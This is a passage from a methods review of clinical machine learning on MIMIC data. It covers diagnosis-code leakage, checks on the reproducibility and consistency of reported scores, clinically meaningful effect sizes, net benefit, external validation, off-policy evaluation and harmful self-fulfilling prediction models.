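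**S²G-Net.** Zi and colleagues state that they extracted all features "strictly within the first 48 hours" to avoid leakage. However, S²G-Net links patients with similar diagnosis codes or similarly worded diagnoses, and includes diagnosis indicators among each patient's fixed features. MIMIC-IV has no list of the diagnoses known at 48 hours. Unless the team used only codes from earlier admissions, which they don't report, the model used information from after the stay.

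Two of the 12 most influential features were the codes J96.2, for acute respiratory failure in a patient with chronic failure, and N17.0, for a form of acute kidney failure. A patient can arrive with either condition, but one who develops kidney failure on day five may stay until day 12 because of it, and the code would then help the model predict the long stay.

It is hard to tell how much this improved the results. GraphGPS also used a graph of similar patients, so the codes may have raised both models' scores without much changing the gap between them. The comparison with models that had no graph is more doubtful. Deleting half of the links between patients barely changed S²G-Net's R², which suggests that the codes' benefit, if any, may have come mainly through the diagnosis indicators. Zi and colleagues could measure the effect by retraining every model without codes from the current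 stay.

The 48-hour window may cause a leak even without the codes, because more than half of the patients left before it ended. If a patient left after 30 hours, the last 18 hours of the window contain no new measurements, and S²G-Net receives a record of which hours have data. The model can therefore learn to infer the end of a stay from the point where measurements stop. The other models in the comparison could have learned this too, so the leak may have raised all the scores. Including only patients who are still in the ICU at 48 hours, and predicting how much longer they will stay, would fix this.

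Drug recommendation models such as MiranDa take the diagnosis codes of a hospital stay as inputs and propose drugs for the same stay. Suppose a patient catches pneumonia on the fourth day and receives an antibiotic. Coders add the pneumonia after discharge, so the model recommends the antibiotic based on a diagnosis that nobody could have made at admission. A code can even describe a side effect of the drug that the model is supposed to recommend.

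The models in such a comparison usually all have the same codes, so the leak may raise every Jaccard score without changing the ranking. But the scores don't measure how well a model would work when a doctor is prescribing and knows only some of the diagnoses.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend using codes from earlier admissions, or diagnoses from a problem list with timestamps. MIMIC has no such list, which leaves only the earlier codes, and patients on their first admission have none. Even a model that predicts readmission on the day of discharge would run before the coders had finished. A practical test for any of these models is to train it three times: with all codes, with codes from earlier admissions only, and with no codes. If the second and third versions lose most of the accuracy, the model depended on codes that would not have been available when it made its prediction.

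### How to reproduce a result

McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, distinguish three kinds of reproducibility: getting the same numbers from the same code and data, getting the same result with new seeds or data splits, and getting it under new conditions, such as at another hospital. They found that code had been released for only about 13% of papers on machine learning for health, compared with about 50% in language processing. The steps below deal with the first two kinds.

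1. Rerun the cohort query on the same version of MIMIC. If the paper has no code, write the query from the text and list every choice that the text leaves open, such as the minimum stay or what to do with repeat ICU stays. The description has failed if two reasonable readings give cohorts that differ by thousands of patients. Shared tools help here. ACES, for example, builds a cohort from a written definition that other teams can reuse, and PyHealth gives each version of a task its own name. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, PyHealth prepared a MIMIC-IV mortality task with laboratory results in 23 minutes, so this step no longer requires a large server.

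2. Match the number of patients and the number who had the outcome. A similar total can hide a serious mismatch. One of the cohorts that Johnson, Pollard and Mark considered their most faithful reproductions had 10,696 patients, close to the original 10,066. But 17.0% of the original patients had died, compared with 6.4% of the rebuilt cohort, so the two groups or their definitions of death must have differed.

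3. Split the data by patient, and check when each input became available. The MIMIC-IV data used by Ramadan and colleagues had an average of 2.3 admissions per patient, so a random split of admissions would put many patients in both the training and test sets. A sign of failure is a score that drops when all of a patient's admissions go into the same set, or when the inputs no longer include anything recorded after the time of prediction.

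4. Tune the baselines as carefully as the new model. They should have the same inputs, a suitable loss function and the same number of trials, and they should include logistic regression and gradient boosting. MEDS-Tab, another shared tool, trains baselines of this kind automatically. If the new model's lead keeps shrinking as the baseline gets more trials, the published gain came at least partly from unequal effort.

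5. Rerun both models with new seeds and new splits, and test the paired differences. The result has failed if the gain changes sign from one split to the next, or appears only with the published seed.

6. Test whether the reported scores are numerically possible. If no set of predictions on the stated test patients could produce them, then either the scores or the description of the test set must be wrong.

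The last step requires only the paper, so a reviewer without access to MIMIC can start there. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) explains how to do it for yes-or-no predictions. If a reviewer knows how many patients in the test set had the outcome and how many didn't, scores such as accuracy, precision and recall depend only on how many patients the model correctly flagged and how many it correctly left unflagged. A program can search for a pair of whole numbers that gives all the reported scores after rounding. If no pair does, the scores are impossible for that test set. The team's free software, mlscorecheck, covers 20 scores for a single test set, but only four when a paper reports averages over several folds.

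The simplest cases can be done by hand. The table below applies the method to the results of tEHR on two tasks.

| | Death in the ICU | ICU readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases with the outcome | 715 | 1,350 |
| Test cases without it | 8,628 | 8,079 |
| Reported recall | 0.485 | 0.514 |
| Correctly flagged, from recall | 347 | 694 |
| Reported precision | 0.422 | 0.430 |
| False alarms, from precision | 475 or 476 | 919 to 921 |
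| Accuracy these numbers give | 0.910 | 0.833 |
| Reported accuracy | 0.910 | 0.843 |

Unlike the scores for deaths, the scores for readmission are inconsistent. The gap of 0.010 is too large to be due to rounding, and all eight models in the paper's readmission table have a similar mismatch. Their scores would fit a test set in which about 13.4% of cases had the outcome, rather than the stated 14.3%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated these scores on a slightly different version of the test set. This probably doesn't affect the ranking of the models, but a team trying to reproduce the results would need to know which version to use.

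Scores can also be possible but misleading. In PyHealth's benchmark for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, five of the six models have an accuracy of exactly 0.8967 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0. A model gets these scores when it predicts that every patient will survive and 89.67% of them do.

For length of stay, a similar check uses the variance of the true stays, which is the square of their standard deviation:

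variance = MSE ÷ (1 − R²)

The variance depends only on the test patients, so every model tested on them should give the same value, apart from rounding. The values for S²G-Net (14.25 ÷ 0.57 = 25.0 squared days), GraphGPS (25.1) and XGBoost (25.5) agree closely. But in Zi and colleagues' table of model variants, removing ethnicity from the inputs improved MSE from 14.25 to 14.21 while R² worsened from 0.43 to 0.42. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a lower MSE on the same patients always means a higher R².

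The paper gives no R² for the version without fixed features such as age and diagnoses, but the formula can be used to estimate it from that version's MSE of 33.43. With a variance of 25, R² would be 1 − 33.43/25 = −0.34, which is worse than predicting the mean. Something probably went wrong in training that version, so its result can't be used to measure how much the diagnosis codes contributed.

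Fazekas and Kovács's test doesn't cover AUROC, because the counts at one threshold don't determine it. The test can't detect leakage either, because a model that uses information from after discharge still produces scores that are numerically possible.

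## Judging whether a difference is large enough to matter

A gain can be real and come from a fair comparison but still be too small to change what a hospital does. Significance tests can't show whether a gain is large enough to matter, because they measure only the strength of the evidence that a difference exists.

### Large samples and tiny differences

The uncertainty of a score shrinks as the number of patients grows, while the true difference between two models stays the same, so any true difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. For example, if two models' AUROCs differ by 0.003, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two scores, the p-value would be about 0.4 on the 3,236 stays of the Harutyunyan mortality test. With the same 0.003 difference, it would be about 0.02 on ten times as many stays and far below 0.0001 on a hundred times as many.

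*From Scores to Safe Sets* compares ways of removing interacting drugs from the same model's recommendations on MIMIC-III. Under the strictest limit on interactions, the best method had a Jaccard score 0.0064 above the next best (95% interval 0.0049 to 0.0078), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of patients. Out of about 27 recommended drugs, an average of 14.66 matched the real prescription with the best method and 14.48 with the next best, a gain of one matching drug in about six prescriptions.

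Dividing a gain by its standard deviation can also mislead. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which measures how much leakage inflates scores on 2,047 datasets, warns that this measure can make a small gain sound large when the gain varies little from one dataset to another. The paper reports a typical standardised effect of 0.93, which is "large" by the usual convention (above 0.8) but corresponds to 0.04 in AUROC. In the invented example of models A, B and C, model B gained exactly 0.002 in all five divisions of the data, so its standardised effect would be infinite.

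### Setting the smallest worthwhile difference

The **smallest worthwhile difference** is the smallest improvement that would justify changing a decision or a system. A research team should set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a figure just below the observed gain.

There is no generally accepted minimum for a meaningful improvement in AUROC, Jaccard similarity or length-of-stay error. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject a minimum AUROC above which a model is "useful", because AUROC ignores how much harm different errors do. Published thresholds apply to particular decisions. For ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, guidance often recommends advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%. Clinicians from different countries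 gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

Doctors, nurses, patients and whoever pays for the system should set the smallest worthwhile difference, because they would use the model and live with its errors. Developers can say what a new model would cost to run, but they can't decide how many false alarms a nurse should accept to find one more patient in trouble.

Suppose an ICU admits 2,000 patients a year and uses a model to choose which of them get an extra review by a senior nurse. The staff decide that replacing the software and checking it again would be worthwhile if the new model found at least four more deteriorating patients a year, or 2 per 1,000 admitted, with no more false alarms. They can compare that threshold with the whole confidence interval for the gain, not just the average.

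| 95% interval for the gain, per 1,000 patients | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2.5 to 4.5 | Large enough to justify the change |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Real, but too small |
| −0.5 to 4.0 | Undecided, more patients needed |

The second result would pass an ordinary significance test and the third would not, although only the third could reflect a worthwhile gain.

The smallest difference that matters, if set in advance, also determines how many patients the test needs. *powerROC* (2025) describes an online tool that calculates this number for a comparison of two AUROCs. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, so a team that cares only about large gains can use a much smaller test set.

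### What a gain in AUROC means

If AUROC rises by 0.005, the new model puts five more of every 1,000 pairs of patients in the right order. But doctors usually have to decide whether one patient's risk is high enough to act on, and rarely have to rank two patients.

The same gain can also come from very different changes. The Harutyunyan mortality test set has 374 patients who died, somewhat fewer than the estimate used earlier, and 2,862 who survived. Pairing each death with each survivor gives about 1.07 million pairs, so a gain of 0.005 is about 5,350 pairs. Moving two of the 374 from the bottom of the ranking to the top would more than account for that gain, and so would moving each of the 374 up past 15 survivors. The first change might bring help to two patients whom the old model had missed completely, while the second might not affect anyone's care.

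The six-patient example used earlier shows that AUROC and treatment decisions can change independently. The two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and the four survivors had 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a hospital acts on any risk of 0.2 or more, it treats five of the six. A new model that raised the 0.4 to 0.6 would improve the AUROC from 0.875 to a perfect 1, but the hospital would still treat the same five patients. Dividing every original risk by three would leave the AUROC at 0.875, but the hospital would then treat only one patient and miss one of the two who died.

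### Calibration and net benefit

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. The simplest check compares the totals:

O:E ratio = patients who had the outcome ÷ sum of the predicted risks

An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average. When Van Calster's team tested ADNEX on 894 women, it had a high AUROC of 0.91 but an O:E ratio of 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Even with a ratio of 1, a model can overestimate risk for some patients and underestimate it for others. A calibration plot reveals these errors by showing what share of patients had the outcome at each level of predicted risk.

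**Net benefit** measures how good the resulting decisions are. It requires a decision threshold (t), the risk at which a doctor would be equally willing to act or not. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains how to derive the threshold from the harm of each error. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The formula then weights false positives accordingly:

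net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so four false positives cancel out one true positive.

| Per 1,000 patients, at a 20% threshold | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 81 |
| False positives | 120 | 122 |
| False positives × 1/4 | 30 | 30.5 |
| Net benefit | 0.0500 | 0.0505 |

For every 1,000 patients, the new model finds one more patient with the outcome and raises two more false alarms. The gain in net benefit is 0.0005, or half a net true positive per 1,000 patients. This is equivalent to raising two fewer false alarms per 1,000 while finding the same number of patients. For the ICU staff who wanted to find at least 2 more patients per 1,000, the gain would be a quarter of that minimum.

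Accepting two more false alarms to find one more patient is worthwhile only if missing a patient is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Staff who thought it only one and a half times as bad would refuse the exchange.

Net benefit also allows a comparison with using no model. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome, acting on everyone gives a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/4 = −0.125, and acting on no one gives 0. The old model improves on acting on no one by 0.05, a hundred times as much as the new model improves on the old one.

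The net benefit of ADNEX shows how much the model could improve decisions about surgery, which cannot be worked out from its AUROC of 0.91. At the 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have given 0.428. The difference is about 14 net true positives per 1,000 women, which is equivalent to about 130 fewer unnecessary operations per 1,000 after allowing for the cancers missed.

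Because doctors disagree about thresholds, a paper should report net benefit over a range of them, in a graph called a decision curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". The range has to be clinically plausible, because a new model that leads only at thresholds no doctor would choose has no practical advantage. For example, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses thresholds from 5% to 50% for opioid misuse screening.

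To judge the size of a difference in net benefit, Van Calster and colleagues point to the **test tradeoff**, which is 1 divided by the difference. This is the number of patients who would have to be assessed with the new model for each additional net true positive. For a gain of 0.0005, that is 2,000 patients. If the new model needs an extra blood test, the hospital has to decide whether finding one more patient is worth 2,000 blood tests. If it uses data already in the record, the burden per patient is much lower and a smaller gain might be enough.

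Net benefit still assumes that acting on a true positive helps the patient. MIMIC data alone can't confirm that.

### Which scores to report

The guidance in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) assesses 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, using two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities are never expected to score better than the correct ones. Second, it should either describe only statistical performance or account correctly for the harm of each kind of error.

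Seventeen measures meet both criteria, including AUROC, the O:E ratio, the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome) and net benefit. The guidance recommends four items as essential:

1. AUROC
2. a calibration plot
3. a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
4. a plot of the predicted risks, shown separately for patients with and without the outcome.

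Van Calster and colleagues warn against the other 15 measures, including AUPRC, accuracy, balanced accuracy, kappa, sensitivity, specificity and precision. The F1 score is the only measure that fails both criteria. They allow sensitivity with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value, to be reported descriptively alongside the four essential items.

Correcting the ADNEX model's underestimated risks improved every strictly proper measure but made most of the improper summary scores, such as F1 and accuracy, markedly worse. A team choosing between the two versions by F1 would therefore have picked the one that underestimated risk.

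The advice on AUPRC is the hardest for MIMIC papers to follow, since many report AUPRC beside AUROC. Supporters of AUPRC argue that AUROC looks too favourable when an outcome is rare, because it doesn't show how many false alarms a model raises for each patient it finds. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUPRC ignores true negatives, changes with the share of patients who have the outcome, and mixes up ranking with usefulness. Their objection is convincing for a claim of clinical value, because net benefit includes false alarms directly and gives each one an explicit weight. A benchmark paper can still report AUPRC so that readers can compare it with older work.

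The guidance covers yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't rank the scores for predictions of length of stay in days. Good calibration on held-out MIMIC patients is also weak evidence of good calibration at other hospitals, because the model learned from the same population. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration most important when a model moves to a new setting.

### Fractions of a point in drug recommendation

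Papers on drug recommendation often report gains of less than one percentage point in Jaccard similarity. A reader can convert these into drugs:

matching drugs = J × (drugs prescribed + drugs predicted) ÷ (1 + J)

With 20 drugs prescribed and 20 predicted per visit, a Jaccard score of 0.500 means 13.33 matching drugs, and 0.505 means 13.42. The gain is about one more matching drug every 11 visits.

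The table shows results on MIMIC-III from three papers: *SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), *HiRef* (Chok, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *SafeDrug* introduced the model of the same name, which uses the molecular structure of drugs. RETAIN is a recurrent network from 2016.

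| Jaccard, % | Logistic regression | RETAIN | SafeDrug | Best model in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 48.65 | 48.87 | 52.13 | SafeDrug, 52.13 |
| Chok and colleagues | 45.94 | 43.42 | 46.43 | HiRef, 48.32 |
| Kang and colleagues | 49.05 | 50.39 | 50.31 | RAREMed, 54.49 |

In the paper by Chok and colleagues, HiRef leads the next best model, MoleRec, by 0.3 points. If both models recommended as many drugs as the doctors prescribed, that would be one more matching drug in about 15 visits. A lead this small is poor evidence that one method is better than another, because the same model's score can change by several points between papers. SafeDrug's score differs by 5.7 points between its original paper and the one by Chok and colleagues, although they followed the original's data preparation. Rankings can change too. Logistic regression is 1.3 points behind RETAIN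 in the newest paper and 2.5 points ahead of it in the paper from 2025.

Two models with similar scores can also behave very differently. In Kang and colleagues' results, logistic regression recommended 17 drugs per visit and RETAIN 25, while doctors prescribed about 20. By the formula above, roughly 12 of logistic regression's drugs and 15 of RETAIN's matched the prescription. RETAIN therefore found about three more of the prescribed drugs but added about five more that the doctor had not prescribed. The 1.3-point gap in score doesn't show this difference. Which model is preferable depends on whether a doctor finds it easier to notice a missing drug or to reject a wrong one.

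Averages can also hide important gains. Kang and colleagues designed their model, GenRxR, to recommend rarely prescribed drugs. Its overall Jaccard score on MIMIC-III was about one point below RAREMed's, but for the rarest quarter of drugs, its score was 30% higher than the best rival's 10.2%, a difference of about 3 points. For a patient who needs an uncommon drug, that difference could matter more than the overall average, although a score of about 13% is still low.

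All these scores rise when a model matches what doctors prescribed, whether or not the prescription helped, and Yang and colleagues note that real prescriptions contain harmful combinations. When they set a stricter limit on interactions, SafeDrug's interaction rate fell from 5.9% to 3.0%, and its Jaccard score fell from 52.1% to 49.6%. The lower Jaccard score doesn't necessarily mean worse recommendations, because some of the lost matches may have been drugs that the patient should not have received together.

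The interaction rate is the share of recommended drug pairs that appear on a list of known interactions. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer listed pair in about five visits. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs, so a model that recommends more drugs can have a lower rate and still produce more interactions. In Kang and colleagues' results, the language model GPT-4o had an interaction rate of 6.0%, compared with 8.3% for the doctors. But it recommended 28 drugs per visit instead of 20, which gives roughly 23 listed pairs instead of 15.

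Prescribing a listed pair of drugs isn't necessarily a mistake. *From Scores to Safe Sets* points out that lists of interacting drugs leave out the severity of the interaction, the dose, the timing and the reason for the prescription.

### Whether small gains add up

Researchers can defend small gains with two arguments, each valid only under certain conditions. The first is that progress usually comes in small steps, and ten gains of 0.005 in AUROC would add up to 0.05, a substantial gain. The second is that a tiny benefit per patient becomes large over millions of patients.

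Gains from successive methods add up only if each method starts from the best existing model and the improvements combine. Two methods that each add 0.005 to the same baseline may add only 0.005 together if they use the same information in the records. The gains also have to carry over to other tasks and hospitals.

In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) tested whether gains had accumulated over a decade of work. They rebuilt 12 models, first released between 2016 and 2025, and compared them on 40 tasks from MIMIC-IV and NWICU, a database from another US health system. Half of the tasks were clinically meaningful, such as predicting kidney injury. The other half required predicting whether a randomly chosen event would occur within a randomly chosen time.

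The newer models were not consistently better. On the clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV, TECO, a transformer from 2025, had an average AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.759 for RETAIN from 2016. MEDS-Tab-large, which applies XGBoost to millions of simple summaries of the record, scored highest in every setting. It reached 0.860, compared with 0.805 for a 2017-style XGBoost model that used a short list of clinical variables. That gain of 0.055 came from giving an old method much more of the record rather than from new network designs.

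This is good evidence against assuming that published gains accumulate, though it has limits. AI coding agents rebuilt the models without input from their original developers, and the study did not systematically repeat training with new seeds. McDermott also helped develop MEDS-Tab and MEDS-EIC-AR, which usually came second.

The study also offers some support for the accumulation argument. When Pollet and McDermott compared the average scores of every pair of models, the model that led in one setting also led in another for 76% to 92% of pairs. Broad differences therefore tend to carry over, but small leads are less dependable. For example, a pretrained network called MOTOR scored 0.008 higher than MEDS-EIC-AR on the random tasks in MIMIC-IV but 0.074 lower on the clinical tasks in NWICU.

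Whether a gain is large enough to matter also depends on how much computing time it takes. On eight of the random MIMIC-IV tasks, MEDS-Tab-large averaged an AUROC of 0.954 and needed 28 hours of computing per task. MEDS-EIC-AR reached 0.945 in two hours, and the older XGBoost model reached 0.911 in 11 seconds. A hospital that retrains its models often might reasonably choose MEDS-EIC-AR and accept an AUROC that is 0.009 lower.

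Small gains add up over a large population, but so do the harms. A gain of 0.0005 in net benefit over a million patients equals 500 net true positives. In the worked example, a million patients would mean 1,000 more true positives and 2,000 more false alarms, and each false alarm takes up someone's time. A large population spreads fixed costs, such as developing and testing the software, over more patients, but it doesn't improve the balance of benefit and harm for each patient. It also multiplies any bias in the estimate as much as a real effect.

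The benefit must also add up across patients. Treating one more patient in time fully benefits that person, however rarely it happens. But if 90 patients on different days each leave the hospital 16 minutes early, the 24 hours saved may not allow it to admit even one more patient.

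## From a better score to better patient outcomes

A higher score on MIMIC helps a patient elsewhere only if the model works at that patient's hospital, staff act differently because of its output, and the change benefits the patient. Researchers have studied these conditions separately, and a few hospitals have tested all three together by using a tool and counting deaths.

### Performance at other hospitals

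External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict death, sepsis and other kinds of acute deterioration. Only 84 (14.7%) included external validation, though the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% by 2023. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospital (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 for about half of the models and rose by more than 0.05 for about one in 20. The review excluded length-of-stay models, so it doesn't show how well those transfer.

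The average loss is about 12 times the gain from 0.850 to 0.853 in the earlier example. The newer model could still keep its lead after the move, because the older model would probably lose accuracy too. But the changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more variation than chance would produce. Much of that variation must come from differences between hospitals and outcomes, which would affect both models. Even a small part that affected the two models differently could reverse a lead of 0.003.

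These tests also cover a narrow range of hospitals. MIMIC or eICU supplied data for 70 of the 84 validated studies, and 36 used no other source, so the usual test moves a model from one group of US hospitals to another. Some papers use the term "external validation" more loosely. In *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, Nguyen and Mittal (2026) trained models on MIMIC-IV and described MIMIC-III as a "temporal external validation cohort". Both databases come from the same hospital, so this test gives little information about other hospitals, and Rockenschaub and colleagues would not have counted it as external validation.

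### The Harutyunyan mortality model at Stanford

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, reproduced the Harutyunyan benchmark's mortality model and ran it on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford.

| | MIMIC-III test set | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 |
| Share of deaths the model flagged | 25.5% | 18.6% |
| Accuracy | 0.896 | 0.907 |
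| Average predicted risk of death | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| Actual death rate | 11.6% | 10.2% |

The fall in AUROC is close to the average in the review. Calibration got much worse. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) rose from 1.11 to 1.46, so 46% more patients died at Stanford than the model predicted. The model missed four out of five deaths at Stanford, yet its accuracy went up because a smaller share of patients died there. Predicting that every Stanford patient would survive would have given an accuracy of 0.898.

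The averages also don't show differences between groups of patients. In MIMIC-III, the model was less accurate for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than for privately insured patients, although the two groups had almost the same death rate. It was also less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. At Stanford, the insurance gap closed, but the gap between Black and White patients remained. When Röösli and colleagues retrained the model on Stanford's data, the overall AUROC rose to 0.872, but the gap between Black and White patients grew.

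The size of that gap is uncertain because Stanford had only 354 stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.80 based on so few deaths has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09. The direction of the gap is less likely to be due to chance, since it appeared at both hospitals.

### Estimating the effect of different treatment decisions

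A model that recommends treatments needs another kind of test, because the records show only what happened under the doctors' own decisions. **Off-policy evaluation** estimates from such records how patients would have fared under a different rule for choosing treatments, called a policy. A common version gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy:

weight = chance of the treatment under the policy ÷ chance of the treatment under the doctors

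estimated outcome = Σ (weight × outcome) ÷ Σ weight

Suppose 100 patients have identical measurements in the record. Doctors gave 20 of them a drug, and 2 of the 20 died. Of the other 80, 16 died. To estimate what would happen if all 100 received the drug, we weight each treated patient by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient by 0. The estimated death rate is 10%, compared with the actual 18%.

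This is correct only if the record contains everything that both guided the doctors' choice and affected survival. The doctors may have chosen the 20 patients because they looked stronger at the bedside, and not recorded that. If those patients had a 10% risk of death and the others a 20% risk, with or without the drug, then the drug has no effect on deaths and the whole 8-point reduction comes from unmeasured severity. The estimate also depends on only 20 people, so one more death among them would raise it from 10% to 15%.

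Few patients receive treatment that matches a policy across many decisions. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, and there is a decision every four hours, the share of patients who match it for three days is 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%, which is about 11 patients out of 7,000. In practice, agreement is not independent between steps, so more patients match, but those who do are likely to be the straightforward cases. Other methods predict or simulate outcomes instead of reweighting patients. They can use all the records, but they rely on the model's extrapolation for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

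Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, used MIMIC-IV to train a model that sets tube-fed patients' calories, protein and water every four hours. They estimate that its policy would lower mortality from 22.8% to 18.8%, but they did not test it on patients. They also found that patients whose feeding departed further from the policy were more likely to die. This could mean that the policy is good, or that the sickest patients were the hardest to feed as the policy recommends.

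Preparing the data can also cause errors. Researchers often group irregular records into fixed intervals, or bins. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 1:10 and raises the insulin dose at 1:30. With four-hour bins, both events fall into the same bin. The usual set-up then pairs the insulin with the blood sugar from the previous bin, so the high reading appears to result from the insulin rather than to be the reason for it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in over 70% of such pairs in MIMIC-IV.

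They then measured the consequences by running each learned policy in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. All three types of model trained on four-hour bins performed worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data. Off-policy evaluation on the binned data had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. With the original timings, the predictions were fairly accurate. Frost and colleagues caution that their simulator may be more sensitive to binning than real care is. *DeepEN* also works in four-hour steps, so it could have a similar error of unknown size.

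Few teams test whether a better score leads to better patient outcomes. Of 50 studies of learned treatment policies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on past records and only three included a prospective trial with patients.

### Shorter stays and deaths after discharge

A discharge policy can shorten ICU stays and still leave patients worse off, so *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* estimates both length of stay and deaths. Its simulations use data from 82,480 ICU admissions to compare three discharge rules with actual practice, with each patient reviewed every 12 hours.

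| Discharge rule | Mean ICU stay, days | Deaths in the ICU | Deaths after discharge | All deaths within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual practice, simulated | 3.44 | 6.2% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Everyone leaves on day 3 | 3.00 | 5.2% | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| Leave unless a danger sign is present | 1.76 | 3.6% | 14.4% | 18.0% |
| Stay until all signs are stable | 40.56 | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86.0% |

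The danger-sign rule cuts the average ICU stay by almost half. Deaths in the ICU fall by 26 per 1,000 patients, but deaths after discharge rise by 15 per 1,000, so the rule may only change where some patients die. Only the last column can show whether patients benefit. A more reckless rule could shorten stays as much and raise total deaths, and it would still do well on a score such as ELOS, which leaves out patients who died.

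In this case the estimated total falls by 1.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.4), but few data support the estimate. After the first 12 hours, fewer than ten patients at each review left the ICU when the rule would have sent them out. Sending everyone out on day 3, however ill they are, should not save lives, yet the estimate for that rule is also lower than under actual practice, by 1.8 points, with an interval that includes no effect. No patient left when the strictest rule would have sent them out, and its estimated death rate of 86% is implausible.

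The simulation also doesn't let patients return to the ICU, but 18.9% of the discharged patients in the data were readmitted within 90 days. The extra days from readmissions could offset some of the time saved. The research team's own checks exposed the thin support, and the team advises against using the results in care without further clinical investigation.

### How an accurate model can do harm

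van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients and keep a good AUROC while doing so. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer patients with advanced cancer radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

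With invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

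A model's predictions can also look worse because the model helped patients. If an alert leads staff to rescue patients at high risk, fewer of them die than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, since the outcomes it was meant to change have stayed the same.

Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past practice of treating everyone or no one. The harmful pattern arises most easily when doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor outlook, as might happen with scarce ventilators. Deterioration alerts direct more care to high-risk patients, so they are less likely to produce this pattern unless the extra care harms some patients.

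### What doctors do with advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on past records and with doctors. The model, trained on MIMIC-IV, recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Off-policy evaluation on 6,928 other MIMIC-IV patients rated its choices significantly above those of the original doctors. By most measures of complexity, this advantage disappeared in the complex cases, where doctors would most want help.

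The team then gave 228 US critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions without advice and in 56.3% with a single recommendation from the model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Following every recommendation would have given only 31.8%, so the physicians often improved on the model's advice.

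Another group saw the same model's list of treatments to avoid and chose an optimal treatment in 42.9% of decisions. The way a hospital displays the advice can therefore strongly affect treatment choices, and benchmark scores don't measure that effect. The experiment measured agreement with experts on paper cases, so it can't show whether patients would have lived longer.

### Trials and other evaluations in hospitals

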